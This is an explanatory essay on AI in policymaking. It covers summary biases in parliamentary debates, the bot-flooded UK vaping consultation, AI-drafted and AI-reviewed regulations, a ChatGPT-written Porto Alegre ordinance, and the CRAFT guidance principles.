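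They first needed a measure that would detect when a summary attributed opinions to the wrong person. In their toy example, John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste and Ringo would prefer pastries. On a common measure of similarity, a faithful summary scored 0.79, one that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72, and a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.62. They therefore had another model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone and compared the reconstruction with the original speech. With this method, the faithful summary scored 0.77 and the one with the swapped opinions scored 0.50.

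Cunningham and colleagues then fitted a curve to the scores:

ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*x*²

Here μ is the expected score for a speech, and *x* is when it came in the debate, from about 0 for the first speech to 1 for the last. For Claude Sonnet 4, β₀ was −0.174, β₁ was −4.410 and β₂ was 3.311. Their figures for this model and GPT-5 imply these scores:

| Model and method | First speech | Middle speech | Last speech |
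|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, all at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, all at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

When Claude summarised a whole debate at once, it represented the first speaker far better than anyone in the middle. Two smaller models left out many of the middle speakers. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this bias.

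Working in stages made the treatment of speakers more equal, although the first speakers lost some of their advantage in Claude's summaries. The model first summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and proposals, then combined the entries under each heading, and finally wrote the summary.

The order of responses may matter less for consultations. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful effect of order, perhaps because the opinions it tested were much shorter than parliamentary speeches. Consult also avoids most of the problem by going back to each response separately. The risk is greater when an official pastes a few hundred long submissions into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the main points.

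Two other biases were harder to remove. Summaries represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so some of the loss may have happened in translation. Summaries also represented left-of-centre parties better, mainly because they omitted more of what other parties had said rather than distorting it. A minister who relied on such summaries could underestimate opposition from the right even if the summaries contained no false statements.

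### 90,835 automated responses

The UK's vaping consultation in late 2023 received 118,756 responses. The health department identified 90,835 of them (76%) as the work of automated programs and analysed the other 27,921. Of the people who answered the question about disposable vapes, 79.6% wanted restrictions on sale and supply, and 69% wanted those restrictions to be a ban.

The government published the number of automated responses in February 2024, but their content emerged only after Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath made a freedom of information request. They published the results in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), almost all the automated responses opposed the restrictions on disposable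 vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news site's account of the paper, adds that if the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions, reversing the result.

Maani and Gilmore couldn't check the department's classification, because it didn't disclose its detection methods in detail and refused to release some of the data. They also couldn't tell who was responsible. They think the consistency of the responses suggests a coordinated campaign. They also point to the tobacco industry's record of organising mass submissions, which is a reason to suspect the industry but doesn't prove it was responsible. *The Guardian* described the programs as AI, but Maani and Gilmore don't say what technology produced the responses.

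The fraudulent responses were crude, which suggests that they were produced by a simple method. All but two of the 90,835 answered only three questions, and none contained any written text. According to the department's published account, the fraudulent data didn't fit the route a person would take through the form, and many duplicates came at high speed from a few internet addresses. A tool like Consult wouldn't have detected these responses, because it would have had no text to analyse. They distorted the tick-box percentages, which officials can calculate without AI.

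A campaign today could have a language model write 90,000 different paragraphs in the voices of shopkeepers, former smokers and worried parents. Consult would process these and report them as themes. Checking internet addresses or asking people to prove that they are human would stop some of this, but Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told *The Guardian* that every such barrier also makes it harder for real people to take part. Automation is also not a reliable sign of fraud. If a tenant authorises an agent to object to a housing bill for her, as in the experiments with agents that speak for named people, the objection is still hers. A department would need to check that a person endorses each response, which is more intrusive than checking for software.

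The University of Bath calls this the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation. Other fields have older cases. In 2021, New York's attorney general found that about 18 million comments in the 2017 dispute over US internet regulation were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced millions of these, and a college student on the other side had produced millions more. Chappell reports in *What the bot?* that AI bots also took part in an informal survey for Perth 2050, a report on the future of the Australian city.

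Claiming that consultation responses were automated can become a way to dismiss the public. Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, from a French anti-tobacco group, accuses manufacturers of using automatically generated responses to pass off their interests as those of citizens. The Critic's *Disengaging from the stakeholders* takes the other side in a dispute about an EU consultation on nicotine taxes, which drew 18,480 responses, most of them from consumers who opposed the taxes. Campaigners had cited an analysis that found terms coined by the tobacco industry in thousands of the responses. These terms are weak evidence of fraud, since a real vaper who reads an industry website may well repeat its vocabulary. They are better evidence that the industry influenced what people wrote, which campaign groups on every side try to do.

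### Models that draft rules

There is much less evidence about drafting than about consultation, and most of it comes from news reports and announcements. No government has published an evaluation of a drafting tool comparable to the evaluation of Consult.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time. The department wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in about 30 days. Its top lawyer reportedly told staff that rules needed to be good enough but didn't have to be perfect. The department also demonstrated Gemini to its staff, and one person who saw the demonstration recalled that the document Gemini produced lacked the text that would become law.

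Speed was the only stated aim in that account. But if nobody tells the model whom to represent, it fills in details from its default stance and the documents it was given. DOCKET found that models' suggestions on proposed rules tend to agree with some kinds of commenter more than others. Notice and comment offers some protection because the public sees the draft before it takes effect, but it would offer less if the agency also used a model to read the comments and write the replies.

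The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team that President Trump set up in 2025, built an AI tool to review federal regulations. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the tool was meant to examine about 200,000 regulations and pick out those that statutes no longer required. An internal presentation estimated that the government could eliminate half of the regulations. The *Post* also reported that the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. A housing department employee said that it had made several errors, including labeling some correct regulations as misreadings of the law. The White House said that it had not approved any single plan.

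The tool applied enacted law in an unusual way, by checking whether the law required a rule. An adviser that treats law as a limit would check whether the law permitted it. Many regulations are neither forbidden nor required, because Congress often gives an agency a general power and leaves the details to it. Such a rule would fail the tool's test even if the agency had adopted it after thousands of people asked for it. The instruction therefore favoured deregulation before the model had read any text. Someone who wanted more regulation could have used the same model to list every power that agencies had not yet exercised.

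In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into lawmaking. The government planned to link federal and local laws in one database with court rulings, government procedures and public services, and to use AI to track the effects of laws and suggest amendments. Officials expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%, but that forecast isn't evidence about the quality of the laws. The announcement didn't identify any law that AI had drafted.

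If the system works as described, it will base its suggestions on existing law and measured effects. Someone must still choose which effects to measure. A system that tracked investment would suggest different amendments from one that tracked workers' wages. The argument that law records public values relies on legislators who can lose their seats, so it is weaker in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. The UAE's Federal National Council is advisory, and the rulers of the emirates appoint half its members.

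A small Brazilian case is better documented than either national plan. In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance that would stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. He submitted the result without telling his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it, and the council passed it unanimously. ChatGPT had added provisions that he hadn't asked for, including a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter. The deadline may well be a good idea, but it became law because ChatGPT suggested it, Rosário liked it, and the other 35 councillors thought he had written it.

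### What the guidance says about whom to represent

In July 2026, Fourie and colleagues published the CRAFT principles, which offer general guidance for policymakers who use language models. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency.

Control means that officials decide what a model does, choose the model and its data deliberately, and remain able to do the work without it. Rigour means checking its output against original sources. Accountability requires a named person to answer for each decision a model contributed to. Transparency requires officials to disclose how they used the model, in more detail when it shaped the substance of a policy than when it only corrected the grammar. Fourie and colleagues themselves disclosed that a language model had written the first draft of their summary table.

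Under these principles, Rosário's colleagues would have known where the 30-day deadline came from. A named housing official would have had to answer for each regulation that the deregulation tool marked for repeal. That official would therefore have had a reason to catch the tool's errors first.

Of the five principles, fairness comes closest to specifying what an adviser should represent. It requires that "the relevant groups, ideas and perspectives must be fairly represented", and under it officials should check at each stage for people the model has left out and find other sources on them. This would help the hesitant respondents whom summaries neglect and speakers of less common languages. But the principle doesn't specify which groups are relevant or what share each should have. In the rent-cap example, one official might think it fair to give landlords and tenants equal space, and another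 might give them space in proportion to their numbers. An adviser that reported the 62%, one that forecast defeat and one that cited the state ban could all satisfy the five principles if somebody checked their facts, answered for their advice and disclosed their use.

A general code may be right to leave this open, since a council and a court need different things from a model. But its transparency principle, which already requires officials to disclose where and how they used a model, could also require them to disclose what they told it to represent. For example, officials could state in one line that a summary "reports the views of the 600 people who responded", so that readers don't mistake it for a poll.

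Some rules specify whose views should count. Under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the UK has to protect its health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. The vaping consultation therefore asked every respondent about links to the industry, and 307 declared one. The government published a summary of their views but didn't consider them when deciding its policy. Excluding their views had almost no effect on the percentages, because the group was small and 64% of those who answered supported restrictions on disposable vapes. The rule also relied on people to declare their links honestly, and the consultation didn't ask about links to the vaping industry, which had more to lose from a ban on disposable vapes.
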